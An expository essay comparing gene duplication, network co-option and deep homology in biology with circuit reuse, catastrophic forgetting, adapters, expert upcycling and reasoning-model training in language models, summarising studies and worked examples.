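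Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that overlap between circuits can be misleading. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, the repeated-name problem and school science questions, in five language models. They first built the circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and even unrelated tasks shared most of these components. On average, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.

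Building the circuits from individual neurons instead increased the difference to 29.4 and 26.8 points. Different tasks now shared almost no neurons, but the same was true of different examples of the same task. Typically, the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4 percent of any one example's circuit. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in one Gemma model behaved much like the neuron circuits.

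Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one explanation for the overlap between circuits. Two tasks may use different features that pass through the same MLP block, so the block appears in both circuits even though the tasks share no computation. Another possible explanation is that some components do general work that every task needs. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

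These results weaken any argument that infers a shared algorithm from shared components. They count less against Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads and also tested what the heads did. Attention heads seem to be more selective than MLP blocks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. For a given task, 73 percent of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. When two tasks shared a head, its output often differed between the tasks.

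Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied how the role of a shared head changes. Their prompts listed the same facts but asked about different ones. In a Gemma and a Qwen model, they altered an early activation so that the model answered about the second fact, even though the prompt still asked about the first. The same later heads then responded to the second fact.

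The heads' effects on one another also changed. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response from a change in an earlier one, using either a rule fitted to the current task or the average of the rules for both tasks. The task-specific rule reduced the error by 53.6 percent in Gemma but by only 5.0 percent in Qwen, so this effect may vary widely between models. Context helps determine what an unchanged head does, somewhat as the surrounding tissue helps determine what an unchanged crystallin does.

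Even a well-documented shared circuit may not be a case of co-option. Merullo and colleagues studied a fully trained model that had learned from names and colours during the same phase of training, so the copying heads may have served both tasks from the start. Li and Subramani followed one model through pretraining, but they measured how consistently it used the same components within a task, not when a component began to serve a second one. To show that the name circuit was recruited for colours, researchers would need saved versions of the model in which the heads already handled names but did not yet contribute to the colour task.

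## Gene duplication and catastrophic forgetting

When a protein has two jobs, as some crystallins do, a change that improves one can harm the other. If the gene is duplicated, the two copies can evolve separately, and biologists have several accounts of what happens to the second copy. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a network's only set of weights, and the network often loses old abilities as it gains new ones.

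### A spare copy that usually decays

The classical account comes from the geneticist Susumu Ohno's 1970 book on gene duplication. One copy keeps doing the old job, so selection no longer protects the other. Most mutations that affect a gene damage it, so the spare copy usually decays into a pseudogene, which makes no working product. Occasionally a beneficial mutation gives the spare a new function before it decays, and selection then preserves both copies. Biologists call this neofunctionalization. If this account is right, few duplicates last long, and in each surviving pair one copy does the ancestral job while the other does something new.

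*Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) compared this prediction with data on how many duplicate genes survive. If mutations disable each copy at rate u per generation, the chance that one copy has stopped working after t generations is about 1 − e⁻²ᵘᵗ. If u is one in a million, most pairs should lose a copy within a few million generations. But in fish lineages whose whole genomes had doubled, 30 to 75 percent of the duplicate genes had survived for some 50 to 100 million years. Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most of these genes had gained new functions.

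Hahn (2009), in *Distinguishing Among Evolutionary Models for the Maintenance of Gene Duplicates*, points out that Ohno described two other ways for a pair of duplicate genes to survive. The copies can divide the ancestral functions between them, or both can keep all the functions because the organism benefits from more of the product. For example, human populations with starchy diets have on average more copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch.

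### Dividing the work by losing parts

Force and colleagues explained the surviving pairs without invoking beneficial mutations. Many genes have several regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that each switch the gene on in a different tissue. If one copy loses the element for one tissue and the other copy loses the element for another, the body needs both copies. Under this model, called subfunctionalization, the two copies together do only what the ancestral gene did.

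Its probability is easy to derive for a gene with two regulatory elements, A and B. Suppose mutations destroy each element at rate r and the coding region, which specifies the protein, at rate c. The two copies have four elements and two coding regions between them, so the chance that the first loss hits an element is

4r / (4r + 2c) = 2r / (c + 2r).

Say the first copy loses A. The second copy must now keep its own A and its coding region, because selection removes any mutant that has no working version of a function. That leaves three possible losses. The second copy can lose B, at rate r, or the first copy can lose either B, also at rate r, or its coding region, at rate c. Only the loss of B from the second copy makes both copies necessary, and its chance of coming first is r / (c + 2r). The probability of subfunctionalization is therefore

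P = 2r² / (c + 2r)².

If the rates are equal, P is 2/9. But regulatory elements are usually smaller targets for mutation than coding regions, and Ward and Durrett (2004), in *Subfunctionalization*, calculate that P is only about 0.014 if r is a tenth of c. With two elements, P cannot exceed one half, because even if c were zero, the second loss would be as likely to hit the damaged copy as the intact one. P rises with more elements, and Force and colleagues put it at 30 percent for five elements, each mutating at 30 percent of the coding region's rate.

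The derivation assumes neutrality, meaning that an individual with only one working version of a function is as fit as one with several, and that beneficial mutations are rare enough to ignore. Losses then spread through the population by chance, at the same rate as they arise. Force and colleagues expect this to hold if the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is below about 0.01.

The assumption fails in larger populations, as Ward and Durrett's equations for neighbouring copies show. After subfunctionalization, losing either coding region or either remaining element is fatal, so fatal mutations arise at rate 2c + 2r. In an individual with one intact gene and one dead copy, they arise at the lower rate of c + 2r. This gives the dead copy a slight advantage, which chance outweighs in a small population but not in a large one. Ward and Durrett found that the probability of subfunctionalization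 falls exponentially as the population grows. Lynch and Force (2000), in *The probability of duplicate gene preservation by subfunctionalization*, estimate that this probability is appreciable in populations with a long-term effective size of about 100,000 or less. We therefore expect subfunctionalization to matter more in fish and mammals than in bacteria.

A pair of zebrafish genes fits the model. Mice and chickens have one engrailed-1 gene, which is active both in the developing forelimb and in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Zebrafish have two, one active in the developing fin and the other in these neurons. Force and colleagues wanted researchers to identify the regulatory elements before accepting this as a definite case.

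Even a clear division of labour between duplicate genes may not last. *The limits of subfunctionalization* (MacCarthy and Bergman, 2007) reports simulations in which the division of regulatory functions peaked and then declined, while genes continued to acquire new interactions. The current functions of two copies are therefore weak evidence of why both were first preserved.

### New functions that come before duplication

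In Ohno's account of neofunctionalization, the new function appears after the gene has duplicated. Two later accounts reverse the order.

In escape from adaptive conflict, a single gene already has two conflicting functions, and duplication lets each copy specialise in one. This account predicts that the ancestral gene had both functions and that each copy became better at its own function after duplication. Under neutral subfunctionalization, neither copy has to improve.

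In *Evolution of an antifreeze protein by neofunctionalization under escape from adaptive conflict*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2010) tested the idea on an Antarctic eelpout, a fish with a protein that stops ice from growing in its body. The antifreeze gene descends from a gene for an enzyme that makes sialic acid, a sugar on the surfaces of cells. According to *The Spruce Budworm Genome*, the ancestral enzyme could already bind ice weakly, and one copy got better at this after the gene duplicated. Christina Cheng told the University of Illinois that the antifreeze protein was later secreted from cells, so it could protect the blood and the fluid around the cells.

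The two functions probably conflicted because the enzyme is needed inside cells and the antifreeze is most useful outside them. The ancestor's weak ice-binding is evidence against the new function having arisen only after duplication. It is weaker evidence for adaptive conflict in particular, because it would be expected under any account in which the new function came before duplication. Evidence that better ice-binding made the enzyme worse, or that the enzyme improved once a separate gene encoded the antifreeze, would point more specifically to adaptive conflict.

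The fourth account, innovation-amplification-divergence, addresses what *Ohno's dilemma* (Bergthorsson, Andersson and Roth, 2007) presents as the main difficulty with a spare copy. The copy has to spread through the population and escape damage long enough to receive a rare useful mutation, although nothing preserves it in the meantime. The paper proposes that selection favours the extra copies from the start. An enzyme has a weak side activity that becomes useful after a change in the environment or a mutation elsewhere. Extra copies of the gene help immediately by making more of the inefficient enzyme, and they also give mutation more targets. Once one copy does the new job well, the bacterium can lose the surplus. The model therefore predicts that the number of copies will rise and then fall, usually leaving two specialised genes.

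Joakim Näsvall and colleagues watched this happen in *Real-Time Evolution of New Genes by Innovation, Amplification, and Divergence* (2012). They started with a *Salmonella* gene whose enzyme had two weak activities, one needed to make the amino acid histidine and the other to make tryptophan. They grew the bacteria without either amino acid, so improving either activity made them grow faster. According to Uppsala University's *Evolution of new genes in the laboratory in real time* (2012), the bacteria accumulated up to 20 copies of the gene. Mutations then made some copies better at the histidine reaction, others better at the tryptophan reaction, and a few better at both. Selection kept the improved copies, and less improved ones could disappear. The process took fewer than 3,000 generations, or about a year.

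The experiment shows that the last two steps can happen quickly under constant, strong selection. It is weaker evidence of how often the first step occurs in nature, because the starting gene already had both activities. Duplication is also not the only possible result. Lundin, Näsvall and Andersson (2020), in *Mutational Pathways and Trade-Offs Between HisA and TrpF Functions*, attribute the specialisation to a strong trade-off between the two activities, and expect a single enzyme to perform both when the trade-off is weak. *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF* reports *Salmonella* in which one gene took on both functions. Mutations that improve an inefficient enzyme can also be slow to appear. *Mutations that improve efficiency of a weak-link enzyme are rare* found that useful mutations elsewhere in the genome were more common, so a population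 may adapt for a long time without improving the enzyme.

The four accounts can all be true of different genes. Hahn concluded in 2009 that there was no clear evidence that any one outcome predominates.

### Reuse without a spare copy

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the network uses for everything else. The loss usually measures performance only on the new examples, so training will make a change that helps with them even if it ruins something else. When a network loses earlier abilities this way, it is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers often keep a copy of the pretrained weights, but the fine-tuned model does not use that copy when it runs, so the copy cannot do the old job for it the way a duplicate gene can.

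*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting with simple facts, such as the capital of a country. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

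The damage also depended on which weights were trained. Training only the MLP blocks did as much damage as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 93 percent, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new facts.

A lack of room in the model does not seem to explain why new facts displace old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real city names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After the model was taught a million new facts with city-like names, its held-out accuracy dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers it dropped by no more than 4 points, although the model learned just as many facts. A lack of room should have caused similar losses in both cases.

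The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the city-like names with random pieces. Before fine-tuning, the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of each kind and those of real cities was 0.45 for random identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for the intermediate names, and 0.71 for the city-like ones. After 10,000 new facts of each kind, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order.

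A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose a matrix W turns the vector k for a place into the vector Wk for its country. Learning a new fact about a place with vector k₁ changes the matrix by

ΔW = ηgk₁ᵀ,

where η is the size of the training step and g points towards the new answer. The output for an old place with vector k₂ then shifts by

ΔWk₂ = ηg(k₁ · k₂).

If the two vectors are at right angles, the old fact is unchanged. The more they overlap, the more the new answer mixes into the old one. Superposed features cause the same interference, but here training makes it permanent.

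Forgotten facts may still be in the network. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the damage could affect recall rather than the facts themselves, and Jain and colleagues had found that a little retraining often restored abilities that seemed lost.

### Protecting the old function

A well-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

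L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The first term rewards learning the new task. In the second, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, so the squared difference grows as training moves the weight away from that value. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the old behaviour depends on the weight. To estimate Fᵢ, one differentiates the log-probability of the model's outputs on old inputs with respect to the weight, squares the result and averages it. The constant λ controls how strongly forgetting is penalised. When λ is 1, the penalty approximates the rise in the old task's loss.

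Suppose a new task needs two weights, a and b, to add up to 1, and its loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Both start at 0. The old task depends heavily on a, with F = 1, and hardly at all on b, with F = 0.01. Without a penalty, training moves both weights to 0.5, and the estimated rise in the old loss is 0.126. With the penalty and λ = 1, a moves to about 0.01 and b to 0.98. The sum is 0.99, so the network has nearly learned the new task, and the estimated rise in the old loss is 0.005.

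This method resembles purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations from a gene that the organism still needs. The method restricts how much the one existing copy can change, and it works well only if some weights are free to change. It also considers each weight separately, so it can miss damage caused by changing several together. Estimating F properly requires data from the old task, which for a language model means pretraining data that few outsiders have.

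Kaplan and colleagues instead estimated F from a sample of known facts. In their test, held-out accuracy was between 78 and 84 percent with elastic weight consolidation and several other limits on the weights, and 78 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation did better, at 91 percent. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy of it as a "teacher". They then trained the model on all the facts while penalising differences between its output probabilities and the teacher's, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, within 1.5 points. The teacher is a real spare copy, but it serves only as a reference during training, and the finished model runs without it.

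Kaplan and colleagues think the output penalty works because forgetting happens when the model gives new answers to old questions, which a penalty on outputs can detect. A limit on how far the weights move restricts harmful and harmless changes alike. Self-distillation also helped when they fine-tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Held-out accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 for standard training, and another language model rated the answers no worse. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

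The results for the largest commercial models in Lundstrom-Imanov's *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) are not reliable evidence. The paper reports that ten closed models lost 28 to 46 points on coding after further fine-tuning, but the work was done without access to their weights, and the paper does not explain how they were fine-tuned.

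### Giving a network extra parts

Other methods leave the old weights alone and train new ones. The most common is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes

(W₀ + BA)x.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter has only 65,536 weights. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

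LoRA adds capacity without duplicating anything. The adapter can alter the layer's output in at most eight directions, which limits change. Removing the adapter restores the original network exactly, but while it is in place it shifts the output for an old input x by BAx, so freezing the old weights does not protect the old behaviour. The 2024 paper on LoRA by Biderman and colleagues is titled *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, however, LoRA was among the methods that did little to prevent forgetting.

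Added blocks can come closer to duplication. In LLaMA Pro, a method that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, engineers copy some of a model's blocks and insert the copies between the originals. Each block adds its output to the vector passing through the network, so a copy has no effect at first if its final weights are set to zero. Training then changes only the copies. As in Ohno's account, the original is preserved while the copy is free to change. But training improves the copied block from the start, whereas an unused gene decays. The copy's output also passes through the later original blocks, so it can still disrupt their function.

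The closest counterpart to duplication is sparse upcycling, which Komatsuzaki and colleagues introduced in 2022. It replaces an MLP block with several identical copies, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. Each copy works from the start and can change with further training. The router determines which tokens each expert processes, much as regulatory elements determine where a gene is active. If the experts come to handle different kinds of token, the result resembles subfunctionalization.

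Duplicated genes and duplicated experts diverge for different reasons. Mutations occur independently in each copy of a gene, so the copies drift apart even if they do the same work. Two identical experts that receive the same tokens with the same weighting get identical gradients, so ordinary training would keep them identical. They can specialise only if the router sends them different tokens or weights them differently.

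More importantly, copying a part does not by itself preserve its old function. After a gene duplicates, the organism still needs that function, so selection keeps at least one copy that can perform it. But if fine-tuning uses only new examples, nothing in the loss prevents all the experts from changing at once. To preserve the old function, engineers have to freeze a copy, include old examples or penalise changes in the old outputs. The results with invented place names also suggest that extra capacity will help only if it keeps new material separate from old.

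### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two in *RL's Razor* (2025). When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task.

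A small example shows why supervised training and reinforcement learning can change a model by different amounts. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the original model gives A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.05 and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If all the training examples use B, supervised training pushes the probability of B towards 1, and the KL divergence from the original model approaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers, but the model produces A eight times as often, so training mostly strengthens A. Even if the model ends up giving only A, the divergence is ln(1/0.40), or about 0.92. Supervised training on A would cause no more divergence than this, so the advantage comes from staying close to what the model already does rather than from the reward itself. Self-distillation brings a similar benefit to supervised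 training.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. When a fact is unfamiliar, the model may never produce the right answer, which leaves nothing to reward. The comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is good evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting on tasks where the model already succeeds occasionally, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning could teach a model 8,000 unfamiliar facts with less forgetting of old ones.

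## Switching on an existing programme in development and in reasoning models

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, one or two mutations restored a whole flagellum because the cell still had every gene for building one. Animal embryos have even more scope for this kind of change. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so the cells of a butterfly's wing also have the genes that build its antennae. A mutation that activates the right gene in the wing might switch on part of the antenna's programme there.

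### How one change can activate many genes

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that switch one another on and off to build a structure. Some of these genes encode transcription factors, proteins that control other genes by binding to their regulatory elements. Suppose the protein from gene A switches on B and C, and the protein from C switches on D and E. Every cell's DNA encodes these connections, so a mutation that activates A somewhere new may also activate the other four genes there, a process called network co-option. Recruiting the five genes separately would take five mutations.

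The new structure can look different from the old one because proteins already present in the new place can block some of the genes or activate others. Network co-option can be tested by damaging the regulatory element through which A switches on B. If A uses the same element in both places, the damage should harm both structures. If B had instead joined the new structure on its own, it would more likely have gained a new element for that role, and damaging the old element would harm only the old structure.

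### Butterfly eyespots

Many butterflies have eyespots, which are eye-like rings of colour on their wings. Biologists had proposed that the gene network that forms them came from the legs, the wing margin, the segments of the embryo or wound healing. In *Butterfly eyespots evolved via cooption of an ancestral gene-regulatory network*, Murugesan, Connahs and colleagues (2022) compared gene activity across these and other tissues in the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. In young pupae, eyespot tissue grouped most closely with the antennae. This is only modest evidence that eyespots reuse the antennal network, because a second method placed them closer to the whole wing.

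The stronger evidence comes from damaging regulatory elements. *Distal-less* and *spalt* are two of the genes that eyespots need. The researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt a regulatory element of *Distal-less* 319 DNA letters long. Editing reaches only some of an animal's cells, so the effects varied between individuals. Some butterflies lost eyespots, some had shortened antennae, and some lacked legs or a hindwing. Disrupting an element of *spalt* also removed or shrank eyespots and altered the antennae, legs, wings and caterpillar horns.

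Murugesan and colleagues then attached a stretch of DNA containing the *Distal-less* element to a gene for a fluorescent protein. The protein appeared in the antennae, mouthparts and legs of butterfly embryos, and later in the centres of the eyespots. In fruit flies, which have no eyespots, the same stretch was active in the antennae, mouthparts, legs and genitalia. The element therefore probably predates eyespots, and the editing shows that eyespots depend on it, so the case passes the first two tests of reuse.

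The network has changed since it was recruited. *Distal-less* switches on *spalt* in eyespots, as it does in fly antennae. But a third gene, *Antennapedia*, switches on *spalt* in eyespots and represses it in fly legs. Earlier comparisons of 23 species suggested that eyespots first evolved without *Antennapedia* and that at least two lineages added it later.

We still don't know how much of the old network the wing recruited. Hundreds of genes have similar activity in eyespots and antennae, but hundreds more do not, and nobody knows why an eyespot stays flat instead of growing out of the wing like a leg. The experiments also tested only two elements. A comparison of several butterfly species, *Evolutionary history of the recruitment of conserved developmental genes*, found a pattern of gene activity that fitted either a single co-opted network that later diverged or the recruitment of genes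 one by one. *Differential Involvement of Hedgehog Signaling in Butterfly Wing and Eyespot Development* favours a single event. Four genes became active in eyespot centres at about the time eyespots appeared, and some lineages later lost that activity but kept their eyespots, as we would expect if co-opting the network had also switched on genes that eyespots didn't need. The shared elements are better evidence for network co-option than either comparison, but only for *Distal-less* and *spalt*.

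An eyespot may reuse more than one existing programme. Banerjee and Monteiro (2025), in *Shared regulatory networks link vein positioning and eyespot ring formation in butterflies*, found that three transcription factors have similar patterns of activity in eyespot rings and in the wing at an earlier stage, when they help position the veins. The rings may therefore reuse a programme for veins, while the centre reuses one for appendages.

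### Digits and bat wings

The development of fingers and toes in land vertebrates seems to reuse a genetic switch that first worked at the other end of the body. It depends on Hox genes, which help establish where each part of the body forms. A University of Geneva press release on EurekAlert! describes these genes as being at the top of a network of thousands of others, so a change in where they are active can have large effects.

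In mice, a long stretch of DNA beside the *Hoxd* genes, one group of Hox genes, contains many of the elements that activate these genes in the digits. Deleting the stretch abolishes *Hoxd* activity in the developing hands and feet. Zebrafish have a matching stretch but no digits. Hintermann, Bolt and colleagues deleted it in zebrafish to find out what it does there (*Co-option of an ancestral cloacal regulatory landscape during digit evolution*, 2025).

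In the fins, the fish version of *Hoxd13* had almost normal activity for the first 48 hours after fertilisation and was only somewhat weaker later. But its activity disappeared around the cloaca, where the gut and the urinary and reproductive tracts reach the outside. The corresponding region in mice develops into the urogenital sinus. In mice with a rearranged chromosome that separated the stretch from the *Hoxd* genes, *Hoxd13* activity in this region almost vanished too.

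Mice and zebrafish both use the stretch near the cloaca, but only mice need it for digits. Hintermann and colleagues therefore propose that its cloacal role is older and that land vertebrates co-opted the whole stretch for digits. The inference is reasonable, but an early fish could have used the stretch both near the cloaca and in the fins, and the ancestors of zebrafish could have lost most of its role in the fins. Deletions in more kinds of fish would help rule this out.

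In work on bat wings, researchers switched on part of an existing programme themselves. In most mammals, the tissue between the developing fingers dies. Schindler and colleagues reported in 2025 that the same cell death occurs in bat embryos, and that the wing membrane grows from other connective-tissue cells. These cells use a programme, including the transcription factors MEIS2 and TBX3, that limbs normally use earlier in development and closer to the body. When the researchers activated both factors in the developing digits of mice, some of the genes for the bat's wing became active and digits fused. The result was far from a wing. But while the butterfly experiments showed that a new structure needs the old programme, this one shows that activating part of a programme in a new place can begin to change the anatomy.

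### Shared genes without a shared structure

Two structures are homologous if they descend from one structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. Biologists use the term deep homology for structures that don't descend from one ancestral structure but still develop using regulatory genes that both lineages inherited from a common ancestor. The usual example is the eye. Flies and mice both need versions of the gene *Pax6* to make eyes, though their common ancestor probably had nothing like either eye.

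Shared genes are not enough to infer a shared structure. Sharks have a late phase of *Hoxd* activity at the tips of their fins, much as mice do where digits form, but *Biphasic Hoxd Gene Expression in Shark Paired Fins Reveals an Ancient Origin* warns against concluding from this that sharks have a forerunner of digits. Cells at the tip of any appendage may respond to similar signals about their position, whatever they go on to build. Woltering, Noordermeer and colleagues (2014), in *Conservation and Divergence of Regulatory Strategies at Hox Loci*, found that the DNA around these genes folds in much the same way in zebrafish and mice, but that zebrafish lack some elements needed to make digits. They concluded that the radials, which are bones in the fin, are probably not homologous to the digits of land vertebrates.

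The zebrafish deletions strengthen this objection, because the fish already had the matching DNA but mostly used it elsewhere in the body. An eyespot can likewise share a gene network with an antenna without being a modified antenna.

### Reasoning steps in a base model

A reasoning model is a language model post-trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers. Some developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Others use distillation, a kind of supervised fine-tuning in which the model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one. With either method, the model learns to check its work, set smaller goals and backtrack when an approach fails. Training might have built these abilities or taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

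Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tested the second possibility in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of a base model and the reasoning model made from it. They first averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote, then used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.

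Next, they ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found where the two predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained one vector to push the base model towards the token the reasoning model predicted. They applied these vectors about 37 percent of the way through the base model's layers, and a small additional network set their strength.

When the hybrid answers a question, both models process the text. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. If their predictions differ, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model generates the next token with that category's vector added. The reasoning model determines when to apply a step, and the base model carries it out.

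Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base).

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, recovery averaged 76 percent over three sets of mathematics problems. For four distilled models it averaged about 8 percent. (The abstract's figure of 11 percent matches the results only if the average includes a fifth model, QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.) Three of the reasoning models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and so allow the fairest comparison:

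| Reasoning model | Training | School word problems | Competition problems | Further competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Recovery depended on both the vectors and their timing. In the two models trained by reinforcement learning that the researchers examined more closely, recovery was about 77 percent. It fell to between 20 and 28 percent with randomly chosen categories, and below zero with random vectors of the same length. Steering at random positions reduced recovery to 28 percent in the larger model and below zero in the smaller one.

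Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, applied to only 5 to 12 percent of tokens, could not supply the answers. This doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because a choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits. Fifty choices could therefore carry nearly 200 bits, while a four-digit answer needs only about 13 bits. But the vectors are the same for every problem, so the base model has no obvious way to decode an answer from them.

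On competition problems, the hardest in the study, the hybrids for the two largest reinforcement-learning models recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the gap. Training may have changed the steps themselves in these models, or a handful of fixed vectors may be too crude to reproduce them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the same two explanations could account for the low figures for distilled models. The method also tests only whether adding a vector can produce a step, not whether the reasoning model still depends on that direction. The butterfly experiments tested for dependence by damaging the shared element.

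### Recruiting old skills in a small world

Because a language model's pretraining is too large to control, Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, built a small world that they could control. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can also output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid.

In pretraining, the agent learned to imitate another agent that repeatedly announced a goal with a letter and then walked to it. The letter A meant the lower right corner, and B meant the upper left. In reinforcement learning, the agent then had the new task of visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, and it received a reward only for completing both. Hanna and Corrado trained four agents, with and without pretraining, and with and without access to the letters.

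Neither of the untrained agents learned the task, because they never found the reward. The pretrained agent that could use letters learned fastest. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. The pretrained agent without letters also began to learn, but much more slowly. Moving down two or three times in a row tended to trigger its old habit of walking to the lower right, so it could start that walk without a letter.

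Outputting a letter takes up a turn and earns nothing, so Hanna and Corrado worked out when training would favour it. If each turn of delay multiplies the value of a later reward by γ, a thought is worthwhile only when

γ × (value after thinking) > value of acting at once.

With γ = 0.9 and a value of 0.5 for acting at once, thinking first is better only if the thought raises the value above 0.56. It can do this only if the agent already has a better way of behaving that the thought can trigger, so an agent that already behaves perfectly never gains by thinking.

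The grid shows that reinforcement learning can reuse old skills through a simple switch and may fail without them. It can't show that language models work this way, since Hanna and Corrado designed the pretraining to supply the two skills that the new task needed. They also tested language models on sums of five four-digit numbers. One Qwen model's accuracy rose from 5 to 96 percent when the prompt included partial sums, which left the model little of the addition to do.

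### Following features through reinforcement learning

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) saved a small Qwen model at 13 points during reinforcement learning on mathematics and trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations from all of them. Each feature therefore had the same direction at every point, so they could track how its strength changed during training.

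Most of the change was in about ten features, in the layers closest to the output. The features that grew stronger mainly marked arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. The model had to put its answer inside a marker to earn the reward, and much of the improvement came from learning to do so. The share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. The share of answers that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

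Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the first score to 19.2 percent, as high as training had. This steering reproduced mostly the format. Du and colleagues write in the abstract that steering recovered about 80 percent of the gain, but they don't explain in the results how they arrived at that figure.

This complicates the hybrid result, because a base model can score badly for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, a base model solved 39.6 percent of school word problems. It solved 74.8 percent with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 76.0 percent after reinforcement learning. On competition problems, the examples closed only about a third of the gap. The hybrids of the larger models also did best on the school problems, so a better prompt might have produced some of the same gains there.

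Du and colleagues found features that mattered for the arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on school problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Holding the arithmetic features at a constant strength in the original model raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, while training raised it by about 34. The features faded as the original model wrote but stayed active in the trained model. This fits the idea that training changes when a model uses the features it already has, and it may explain why constant steering helped so much less than the well-timed steering in the hybrid.

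The study provides less evidence on whether training creates new features. The autoencoder left about half the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed a new feature. The original model had also already been post-trained, so even a feature it already had may not have come from pretraining. The abstract mentions a synthetic test for new features, but the paper reports no results from it.

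### Whether training extends what a model can solve

The dispute over reinforcement learning turns largely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 5 to 45 percent. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96 to 50 percent, because it no longer solves the second problem.

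Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already reach, without adding new ones.

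Du and colleagues obtained a similar result on a small scale. They found 29 school word problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5 percent of them in one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The problems were too few and too easy to show much about what training can do at the limit of a model's ability.

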